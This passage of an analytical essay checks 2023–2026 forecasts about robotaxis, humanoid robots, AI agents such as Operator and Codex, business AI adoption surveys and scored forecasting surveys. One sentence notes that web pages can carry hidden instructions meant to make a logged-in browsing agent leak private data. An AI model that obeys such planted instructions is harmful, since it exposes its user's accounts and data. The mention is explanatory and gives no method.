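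Chinese makers have shipped far more humanoid robots than Tesla and Figure. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, including more than 5,000 from AgiBot, more than 4,000 from Unitree, about 1,000 from UBTech, and around 150 each from Tesla and Figure. Omdia's estimate for Tesla is lower than Musk's "several hundred", perhaps partly because it leaves out robots that Tesla built but kept in its own laboratories. A 2023 forecast that factories would make thousands of humanoids in 2025 would have been correct worldwide, mostly because of Chinese companies.

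Most of these robots did not replace workers, though. Research and education made up nearly three quarters of Unitree's humanoid sales in the first nine months of 2025, according to the filings for its share listing. Others danced on stage, greeted visitors or collected training data. UBTech, which sells to factories, told the Financial Times that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes. A buyer can accept that in a trial, but buying at full scale makes little financial sense unless the robots are very cheap or work through the night.

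| Maker | Robots | Paid work without remote operators |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Several hundred by January 2026; output since then undisclosed | None disclosed |
| Figure | About 150 shipped in 2025 | Loading parts at one BMW factory |
| 1X | Pre-orders from October 2025 | None shown at that time |
| AgiBot | More than 5,000 shipped in 2025 | Some; many used for data, reception and shows |
| Unitree | More than 4,000 shipped in 2025 | Little; mostly research and education |
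| UBTech | About 1,000 shipped in 2025 | Some factory tasks, at 30–50% of human productivity |

### Why physical machines arrive late

An improved chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release. A company deploying robotaxis or humanoid robots has to make them handle unusual situations, gather evidence that they do, get permission to operate them, build them in large numbers, and keep them clean, charged and repaired. These tasks partly overlap, but a delay in any one can hold up the rest. People also blame delays on these tasks too readily, so each explanation is worth checking against an actual case.

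Most driving is routine, so a car can seem finished after a thousand good trips even though many rare situations remain that it can't handle. In the Cruise crash, the car's software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. That is nearly always sensible, but it is terrible if a person is under the car. Waymo had far more experience and still had to recall its software in December 2025, after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin.

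Tesla's early months also fit this explanation. With only a dozen or so cars, the service had already had the incident at the railroad crossing and another in which a car drove down a lane for oncoming traffic. If Tesla had removed the monitors on the promised date, nobody would have been there to correct such errors.

Even if a car is safe, showing it takes a very large number of miles. Suppose the chance of a certain kind of accident is r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. At higher accident rates, a clean record would be surprising, so a company with no accidents in n miles can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n.

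American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, used this rate to calculate in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. Waymo was only approaching that distance by the end of March 2026, with more than 220 million autonomous miles. Tesla reported nearly 2 million unsupervised miles in October 2026 (ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026)), too few to reveal much about its death rate.

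Ordinary crashes are easier to measure. Police record about one crash for every 500,000 miles that Americans drive. Tesla reported no notable incidents in its 380,000 unsupervised miles up to July, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). By the same formula, a fleet with roughly four times the human crash rate could have produced that record by luck. Tesla also chose the word "notable", which might exclude minor crashes that police would record.

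In January 2025, Musk said Tesla's robotaxis should be "way safer than human". In July, he promised to expand the service from a dozen cars to half the country in six months. He could not have kept that promise and met his own safety standard, because the company would have been expanding without evidence that the cars were that safe.

Musk made his robotaxi forecasts conditional on regulatory approval, but regulation explains only part of Tesla's miss. Texas required no special state permit for driverless taxis in 2025, yet Tesla kept safety monitors in its Austin cars until January 2026. California does require permits for driverless service, which Waymo has. Tesla runs its Bay Area service with a human driver under an ordinary charter permit. As of early 2026 it had not applied for a permit to test there without a driver, so the delay was at least partly its own choice.

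Waymo is a better example of regulation holding back robotaxis. It announced that it would carry passengers in Washington, D.C., in 2026, but early that year the city's law still required a human who could take over. In February 2026, New York's governor withdrew a proposal that would have allowed commercial robotaxis outside New York City. Waymo's cars were already driving themselves in several other cities, so the software was plainly not the obstacle.

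Software and operations, rather than hardware, held back Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla built more than 440,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars in the second quarter of 2026, while its robotaxi fleet numbered in the dozens. It could easily have supplied ten thousand more cars to the service.

Hardware is central for Optimus. Musk says the robot has around 10,000 unique parts, and almost none of them existed before, so Tesla had to create the supply chain as well. Yield, the share of finished units that work, falls quickly as the number of parts grows. If each of 10,000 parts had a one-in-10,000 chance of a fault, only 37% of the robots would be free of faults (0.9999 to the power of 10,000). Inspectors can catch faults earlier and many faults are harmless, but this effect helps explain why the early output of a new machine tends to be low.

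The hand is the most problematic part of Tesla's Optimus robot. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and that the hand's custom gears are still not reliable enough. Musk also wants to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. In 2025, The Information reported that Tesla had a stock of Optimus bodies that lacked hands and forearms.

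Optimus needs better AI as well as better hands. Tesla can train its driving software on billions of miles driven by its customers, but there is no comparable fleet of humanoids. It therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. Tesla will use much of the first year's output to develop the product, so forecasts that count those robots as already at work will again be too high.

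**Operations**, which include placing cars where riders want them, get less attention than the other causes, though Tesla's finance chief named them in July 2026 as a reason for growing slowly. Even Waymo, after years of practice, drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A fleet can grow quickly while each additional car earns less.

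### What a count of vehicles leaves out

Tesla briefly passed Waymo on the Texas register on 10 November 2026, with 1,302 vehicles to Waymo's 1,297, and a week later it led by 1,507 to 1,321. The register lists only the vehicles a company may run, though some coverage treated these figures as Tesla overtaking Waymo. As Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) acknowledges, the register doesn't show how many vehicles carried a passenger that day, in which cities, or how often. Paid rides are a much better measure, but Tesla publishes no count comparable to Waymo's.

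Tesla's mileage total is also ambiguous. In early December the company announced more than 10 million autonomous miles but gave no breakdown, so the total may include supervised rides and testing before the paid service began (UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles*).

The most serious omission from fleet counts is remote help. Robotaxi companies employ people who watch the cars' cameras from an office and answer questions when the software is unsure or, in some systems, steer. A fleet of 1,000 cars with 20 of these assistants is close to what most people mean by driverless, but with 1,000 assistants it would be an expensive taxi company with remote drivers.

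Published figures on human support for robotaxis vary widely. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive replied that its cars used remote assistance only 2% to 4% of the time. Waymo told the US Senate in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for around 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Tesla's plan for Austin included remote assistance from the start (Electrek), but the company has published no comparable ratio.

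A low ratio can also understate how much the cars depend on help when something unusual happens to many of them at once. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat dark signals as four-way stops and passed thousands of them, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote workers. So many requests came at once that they piled up, cars stood still in the road, and Waymo suspended its service.

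## AI agents at work in 2025

Software agents need no factories or depots, so forecasts about them faced few of the obstacles that delayed robotaxis and humanoid robots. OpenAI made the two best-known ones in January 2025. In *Reflections* (2025), a blog post, Altman wrote that 2025 "may" be the year the first AI agents "join the workforce" and have a material effect on what companies produce. On 21 January Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said at Davos that 2025 was the year ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025) reports that his examples were filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, and quotes him as saying, "We're going to be able to do that, no question."

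Altman's "may" makes his forecast hard to call wrong. He gave no probability, and if he privately thought the chance was 40%, a miss would have been no surprise. A few agents at a few companies would be enough to count as the "first." Changing the output of companies is harder to achieve, though he didn't say how many companies. Still, a company head is unlikely to put something he considers a long shot in a New Year message, so a miss should count somewhat against him. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) dropped the "may" and reported that agents "will" join the workforce, while Fortune (2025) kept it.

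Weil hedged much less, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025) reports that he repeated the forecast in March without qualification. He mixed a capability forecast (ChatGPT will be able to fill out a form) with a deployment forecast (it will be filling out forms for people), and the two fared differently.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent

Two days after Weil spoke, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses websites, to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Operator repeatedly takes a screenshot, reasons about the next step, and clicks, scrolls or types with a virtual mouse and keyboard until it finishes or needs the user. Because it works through the same interface as a person, it can in principle use any website.

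OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that the model behind Operator completed 38.1% of the OSWorld computer chores, compared with 22.0% for the best earlier system and 72.4% for people. It managed 58.1% on WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation shopping sites and forums, where people manage 78.2%. On WebVoyager, which has mostly simple tasks on live websites, it reached 87%. OpenAI also ran a few everyday errands ten times each:

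- Enter a shopping list in a to-do app: 10 successes
- Find a Seattle townhouse that meets several conditions: 3
- Find a London concert hall for 150 people: 8 with detailed hints about how to use the site, 3 without
- Format a short text in an unfamiliar web editor: 4

Even ten successes in ten trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is above about 74%. OpenAI also picked the tasks to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, so their average means little. The concert hall result is the most informative, because a user who has to explain which filters to click has already done part of the task.

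The user also had to stay nearby, because Operator handed back control for passwords and CAPTCHAs. It asked for confirmation before submitting an order or sending an email, and it declined banking transactions. Axios (2025) wrote at the launch that OpenAI had shown only slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order groceries. In May OpenAI moved Operator to its stronger o3 model, but VentureBeat (2025) noted that Operator was still a "research preview" on the $200 plan.

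ChatGPT agent replaced Operator on 17 July. It combined Operator's browsing with a tool for writing research reports, and it was open to ordinary paying subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggests requests such as buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four and turning an analysis of three competitors into slides. The agent scored 45.5% on a spreadsheet-editing test, against 71.3% for people. On OpenAI's internal test of professional work, expert judges rated its output as good as a human's or better in roughly half the cases.

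These scores did not lead to regular use. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the effort, reported that ChatGPT agent peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch and fell below one million within a few months. OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use it. The peak was about 11% of the 35 million who paid, but 0.6% of all 680 million. Only paying users, about 5% of the total, had access, so OpenAI could not have reached 10% of all users without opening the agent to free accounts. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

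Some of the fall is normal, because a launch attracts people who try a product once. The usage limit doesn't explain it, since most subscribers got 40 messages a month, which is plenty for someone who wants to use the agent once a week. The Information's source said people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browsing agent, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also cites problems with speed, reliability and security. The usage figures can't separate these causes, but they show that most people who tried the agent didn't find it worth returning to, which is enough to make Weil's deployment forecast too aggressive.

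Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, concludes in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that agents fell far short of the forecasts. In one case he describes, ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real-estate website. He also cites Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who spoke of "overpredictions going on in the industry" and thought "Decade of the Agent" was a better description than year of the agent.

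A reporter's trial like this shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. Reporters are more likely to write about an agent that spends fourteen minutes stuck on a menu than one that completes a booking, so published trials lean towards failure, just as companies' demonstrations lean towards success. The drop-down case is more persuasive than most because OpenAI's own test of a property search succeeded only three times in ten, though with an earlier model.

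Newport also misdates the coding agents, which affects his conclusion. He writes that agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become adept "in previous years", so he treats them as the reason for the optimism. But Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released Codex that April, so they are part of the record for 2025 and the strongest evidence in Altman's favour.

### Why small errors ruin long tasks

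If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step task with a 95% chance of success at each step therefore has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of success overall.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

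If Operator's townhouse search took 20 steps, three successes in ten attempts would correspond to a success rate of about 94% per step. An agent can therefore look nearly perfect in a short demonstration and still fail most of the time on a real task.

Real agents differ from this model in two ways. First, they can notice and repair mistakes. If an agent repairs half of its errors, a 95% success rate per step effectively becomes 97.5%, and it completes the 20-step task about 60% of the time. Second, errors are often not independent. An agent that can't operate a certain menu will fail at it on every attempt, so retrying only wastes time.

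The formula also explains why agents can become useful quite suddenly. A seemingly small improvement in reliability per step, from 95% to 99%, more than doubles the success rate on a 20-step task.

### Why coding was different

Willison, a programmer who follows these tools closely, names coding and search as the two kinds of agent that took off in 2025. Search agents, which spend fifteen minutes or more gathering material for a report, became somewhat less popular once ordinary chatbots could produce similar results faster. Coding agents kept growing. Anthropic released Claude Code without a separate announcement, yet by 2 September it had run-rate revenue of more than $500 million, and usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) quotes those figures and notes that the group had predicted in its April 2025 scenario that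 personal assistants would struggle to attract users while coding agents took off.

Gary Marcus told Newport that agents built on large language models would never deliver what the companies promised, because they were "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". But coding agents run on the same kind of model as ChatGPT agent, so the difference in their performance must come largely from the kind of work they do.

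A program either runs or gives an error message, and many software projects have automated tests that check each change within minutes. A coding agent can use these results to fix its mistakes, which keeps errors from multiplying from step to step. An agent that books the wrong date on a website rarely gets such a clear signal.

Programmers can easily undo a bad change because they keep earlier versions of their code. A sent email or a non-refundable ticket is much harder to reverse, so Operator kept asking users for confirmation.

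Code, commands and error messages are all text, which language models handle best, whereas Operator had to locate buttons from the pixels of a screenshot.

A coding agent works mostly on files its user controls, but a web agent visits strangers' pages while logged in to the user's accounts. Those pages can contain hidden instructions meant to make the agent leak private data, a risk OpenAI warned about when it launched ChatGPT agent.

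The size of the task probably matters as much as any of these. If a job takes T minutes by hand, the agent succeeds with probability p, and briefing and checking it takes s minutes, the average saving is pT − s minutes. As an invented example, suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time. It saves nothing on a restaurant booking that takes five minutes by hand and two minutes to supervise, but it saves an average of 33 minutes on a programming fix that takes two hours by hand and 15 minutes to supervise. A programmer might therefore pay for an agent that fails more often than not, even though the same success rate gives a diner no reason to use one.

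Some companies outside software used agents too. In December 2025 Fortune reported that Capital One, an American bank, had built its own system of cooperating agents and cut its response time fivefold. City AM's *2025 was set to be the year of AI agents* quotes Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, saying that he had cut his customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. If so, agents had joined the workforce at Salesforce by any reading of Altman's words. But Salesforce sells such agents, and Benioff spoke of having "rebalanced" his staff, so some of the 4,000 may have moved to other jobs there.

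### What changed in 2026

Agent use grew greatly in 2026, starting with coding tools. The figures are for weekly users, and all come from OpenAI except those for ChatGPT agent.

| Date | Product | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 4 million, paying |
| A few months later | ChatGPT agent | Under 1 million, paying |
| Spring 2026 | Codex | 3 million |
| 2 June 2026 | Codex | Over 5 million |
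| 21 July 2026 | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 10 million |
| Late September 2026 | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 35 million |

ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on 9 July 2026, makes spreadsheets, slides and documents and can work on a project for hours. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports a September user figure that is nearly nine times ChatGPT agent's peak but still only about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

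The growth is no longer confined to programmers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that about 20% of Codex users in June were knowledge workers outside software development, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's logs, found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year.

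These data are good evidence that people are handing agents bigger jobs, but weak evidence about what companies produce, because agents may not complete the eight-hour tasks people submit. Johnston and colleagues, who all work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, also report that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI text a month in June 2026 as in November 2025. Those employees are very unlikely to have done 13 times as much legal work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) notes that nobody has audited the user counts, that they don't show how many users pay or keep returning, and that Altman repeatedly reset usage limits to encourage adoption.

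Altman's forecast came true late for software developers. Agents joined their work in 2025, and by April 2026 the company that He and colleagues studied was merging about twice as many changes per developer as in early 2025, though agents may not account for all of the increase. The forecast came partly true in customer support, but the evidence there comes largely from Salesforce. For most other office work, it still looks too aggressive in December 2026. The best agents completed only about a quarter of the professional assignments in the Berkeley test in July, and the business surveys show much more experimenting than change in results. In a later article, *Why Isn’t AI Taking Our Jobs?*, Newport grants that AI is starting to affect office work, in ways "both weirder and less dire" than people had predicted.

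OpenAI claimed in spring 2026 that companies were "past the experimentation phase" and that AI "is now doing real work", but it sells the agents. A clearer sign is that it is building them into its main product. Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions* reports that OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT Work into the ordinary chat window. Agent users will then be harder to count, because people will start questions and tasks in the same place.

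ChatGPT can now also run the kind of errands Weil described, almost two years after he forecast them. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", personal agents that run all the time and browse the web on their own remote computers, and on 2 December it announced that they were available on the $20-a-month plan. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that a dot can sign in to websites with the user's permission, whereas with Operator, users had to sign in themselves. A dot can also pay for purchases, but so far only for American subscribers, who must confirm every payment. OpenAI has not said how many people let dots run errands for them.

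## Business adoption forecasts against surveys

Deloitte, Gartner and Forrester advise companies on technology, and each year they forecast how many businesses will have adopted a new technology by a certain date. Their AI forecasts are hard to check because surveys by statistics offices, central banks and consultancies put the share of businesses using AI anywhere from about a fifth to nearly nine tenths. A forecast can therefore be right by one survey and wrong by another.

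### Deloitte's forecast under two definitions

In late 2024 Deloitte forecast that 25% of companies using generative AI would "launch agentic AI pilots or proofs of concept" in 2025, and 50% in 2027. Deloitte's accompanying press release said instead that 25% of these companies would "deploy AI Agents by 2025". A proof of concept is a small trial of whether an idea works, but most people would take "deploy" to mean that staff or customers use the agent.

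In Deloitte's own 2025 survey, 38% of organisations were piloting AI agents, 14% had agents ready to deploy, and 11% were using them in production.

| Reading of the forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies run pilots | 25% | At least 38% | At least +13 points |
| Companies use agents in production | 25% | 11% | −14 points |

Deloitte's forecast was too cautious as worded in its report and too aggressive as worded in its press release. Adding the 14% with agents ready to deploy would bring the deployment figure to exactly 25%, but those agents had not yet been deployed.

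The forecast still fails on the second reading, even though it covered only companies that use generative AI and the survey covered all kinds of organisations. If only organisations that used generative AI could have agents, the 11% with agents in production would be at least 25% of those users only if 44% or fewer of the organisations used generative AI. A McKinsey survey that year found that 88% of organisations regularly used AI of some kind.

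McKinsey's figures for agents fall between the two readings. Its surveys ask whether an organisation is "scaling" agents in at least one part of the business, a stage beyond piloting. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27% of organisations with revenue above $1 billion and 21% of smaller ones were doing so in mid-2025. If "deploy" means scaling in this sense, Deloitte's forecast was about right.

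By mid-2026 the share had risen to 40% among large organisations and was 22% among smaller ones. With 595 respondents from large organisations, sampling error on the 40% is about four points either way, so the rise is real, at least among respondents to McKinsey's surveys. Deloitte's forecast of 50% is for 2027. Counting pilots, the share was already 57% for large organisations and 40% for smaller ones. To reach 50% on scaling alone, large organisations need another ten points and smaller ones need to more than double their share.

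### Why the surveys disagree

The broadest American evidence comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys part of a sample of 1.2 million businesses every two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares it with the Real-Time Population Survey of workers and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which covers executives. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports an estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of the bank's training programme for small businesses.

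| Survey | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September 2025 | American firms | AI in producing goods or services, past two weeks | 10% |
| Census Bureau, around the end of 2025 | American firms | AI in any business function, past two weeks | 18% |
| OECD, 2025 | Firms with 10 or more staff | Any AI | 20% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | American workers | Generative AI for their job | 41% |
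| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | American firms, weighted by staff | Any of seven kinds of AI | 78% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Alumni of its programme | Any AI | 86% |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Organisations in 97 countries | Regular AI use in at least one function | 89% |

**Weighting** explains part of the spread. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employ 56%. U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 37% in that largest group and 32% among firms with 100 to 249 staff. Suppose it is 18% among firms with fewer than 50 staff and 25% among those with 50 to 99. If each firm counts once, the national figure is

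0.95 × 18 + 0.026 × 25 + 0.015 × 32 + 0.009 × 37 ≈ 19%.

If each firm counts in proportion to its staff, it is

0.266 × 18 + 0.076 × 25 + 0.097 × 32 + 0.562 × 37 ≈ 31%.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, gives almost the same pair of figures from actual data. It found that 18% of firms used AI and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

Differences in samples and weighting don't seem to be the main reason the surveys disagree, although Allen thinks they probably are. The executives' survey gives 69% even without weighting by staff. It includes more large firms than the Census sample, but applying the Census rates for each firm size to its mix of firms would give only about 27%. The remaining 42 points must come from other differences, such as which firms agree to join a panel, who answers for them and, above all, what the question asks. The Atlanta Fed's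 list of seven technologies includes robotics and data processing with machine learning, which many firms used long before ChatGPT, while the Census Bureau asks only about the past two weeks.

A change in wording alone can nearly double a survey figure. For two years the Census Bureau asked businesses about using AI "in producing goods or services", and the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function, and the share was then 17.3%, according to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. By July 2026 it was about 22%. Around seven of the 18 points between the first and last figures came from the new question, so joining the two series to show sixfold growth in under three years overstates the increase.

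The older question also misled sceptics. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from late-2025 Census data that AI use, weighted by staff, had slipped to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". The broader measure rose by about four points over the next eight months.

How intensively AI is used matters most when a forecaster says "deploy". In the workers' survey, 41% used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. Among Goldman Sachs's alumni, 86% used AI and 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. Spending is another measure. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026, but that figure seems to come from Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses and whose customers are unlikely to be typical.

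### Gartner and Forrester

Gartner (2023) forecast in October 2023 that by 2026 more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI models or put applications built on them into production. A company meets the first condition if one team has tried a model, and large companies have almost certainly passed 80% by that measure. The second condition is harder to meet. In official surveys, 37% of American firms with 250 or more staff used AI of any kind in spring 2026, and the OECD figure for firms of that size was 52% in 2025. So a client who took the forecast to mean that four in five companies would be running generative AI in their daily business by 2026 probably expected too much.

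Gartner's *What Generative AI Means for Business* made a bolder forecast, that 75% of businesses would use generative AI to create synthetic customer data by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2023. Synthetic data are invented records that resemble those of real customers. Only about 22% of American firms used AI for any purpose in July 2026, so the share using it for this one can't have been higher. Even in McKinsey's sample, more than four in five of the organisations that use AI would have to be creating synthetic customer data for the forecast to be right. The forecast was far too aggressive however "businesses" is defined.

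Gartner also forecasts failures, and these forecasts are too optimistic about AI if more projects fail than predicted. In July 2024 Gartner (2024) forecast that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025. Deloitte's report on agents cites a figure from around that time that only 30% of generative AI pilots reached full production. Some of the other 70% were still running, but Gartner would be right if companies dropped fewer than half of them. The forecast very likely held, though a failure rate of 90% would also have confirmed it because it said "at least".

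In June 2025 Gartner (2025) forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak controls on risk. That deadline is still a year away. McKinsey's figures show no general decline in agent use so far, but they count organisations rather than projects, so a company that cancels most of its agent projects and scales one can still count as scaling agents.

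The same announcement forecast that in 2028 agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions and be included in 33% of business software applications. Two months later, in August, Gartner (2025) forecast that 40% of such applications would have "task-specific" agents by the end of 2026. The terms differ slightly, but together the two forecasts would imply that the share of applications with agents would fall between 2026 and 2028.

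The August forecast falls due this month and will be hard to check, because business surveys count firms rather than applications. Vendors could also reach the 40% by renaming existing products. In June, Gartner complained of "agent washing", in which vendors relabel chatbots and older automation tools as agents, and it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were genuine.

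Forrester is unusual in publishing a review of its own forecasts. Its *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* covers four hits and two misses, which Forrester describes as only some of the year's predictions. One hit was the prediction that three out of four companies that tried to build ambitious agent systems on their own would fail.

Forrester may well have been right that this forecast came true, but its evidence is thin because it had no count of the companies that tried to build their own agents. It cites an MIT report that 95% of organisations investing in generative AI were getting no return, and adds its own estimate that agents were "in the same ballpark". The MIT figure covers all generative AI, whether bought or built in-house, so it can't show that companies building their own agents failed more often. It also fits badly with McKinsey's survey of the same year, in which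 Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) found 39% of respondents reporting some effect of AI on their organisation's operating profit.

One of the misses Forrester acknowledged was its forecast that AI would push many more large companies to place their chief data officer under the head of IT. The share that did so fell instead. Forrester was more cautious for 2026, forecasting that companies would delay a quarter of their planned AI spending until 2027. In McKinsey's survey, a fifth of respondents said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, but 60% expected to invest more over the next year, so a delay on that scale looks unlikely.

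### Companies' forecasts about themselves

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, so their forecasts can be compared with later survey results. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that made this comparison. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Later, use grew faster than firms expected. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

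Forecasts of how AI will affect companies have a much worse record. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, 14% said it had. The 552 people who answered both surveys show the same pattern, so a change in the sample doesn't explain it. The share expecting cuts has since risen to 39%. If that is too high by the same factor, about 17% will report cuts in 2027. In 2026, 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before, although 80% said it had made them personally more productive.

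*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. For the next three years, they forecast, on average, 1.4% higher productivity and 0.7% fewer jobs. These changes are much smaller than those AI company heads have publicly forecast, and the period the executives' forecasts cover ends around the start of 2029.

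Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, made the best-known forecast by a company about itself. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. In August its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company could shrink from about 3,800 employees to 2,000 over the following years.

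In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again. He said it had focused too much on cost, that the result was "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a human. Many newspapers reported this as the failure of Klarna's AI experiment. But in November 2025 Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than at its launch. By then the company had about 2,900 employees.

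The volume forecast therefore held, and the headcount forecast was still on course, by the company's own figures. Klarna was wrong to claim that customers would be just as satisfied. It had based that claim on one month of data, when satisfaction scores could show little about the rare, complicated cases in which people most want a human. Klarna was also preparing to go public, and the savings from AI were part of its pitch to investors.

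## Scored forecasts on platforms and in surveys

Klarna chose the measures it used to judge its assistant. The organisers of forecasting surveys and platforms set the criteria in advance and score everyone's forecasts against the same outcomes. This makes it possible to test whether people who expect very powerful AI soon are worse at predicting the next twelve months.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited people to forecast several AI indicators for 31 December 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. All questions were optional, and each numerical one received between 317 and 380 answers.

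The organisers recruited people on X, through a monthly newsletter and through their own contacts. Researchers with large followings, such as Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, shared their forecasts, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) notes that some of their followers may have taken part. The respondents were therefore self-selected and already followed AI closely. Most respondents (73%) claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less.

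Half of the respondents expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The organisers defined this as AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters of respondents also saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If expecting rapid AI progress makes people overpredict, this group should have overpredicted.

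Five of the questions asked for the best score on a benchmark. OSWorld is the set of computer chores on which OpenAI tested Operator. The other four were:

- SWE-bench Verified: 500 real problems from Python projects on GitHub, which a model has to fix by editing the code
- Cybench: 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions
- FrontierMath: hundreds of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check
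- RE-Bench: seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1

The remaining two questions were about the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who tell Gallup that computers or technology is the country's most important problem.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
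|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
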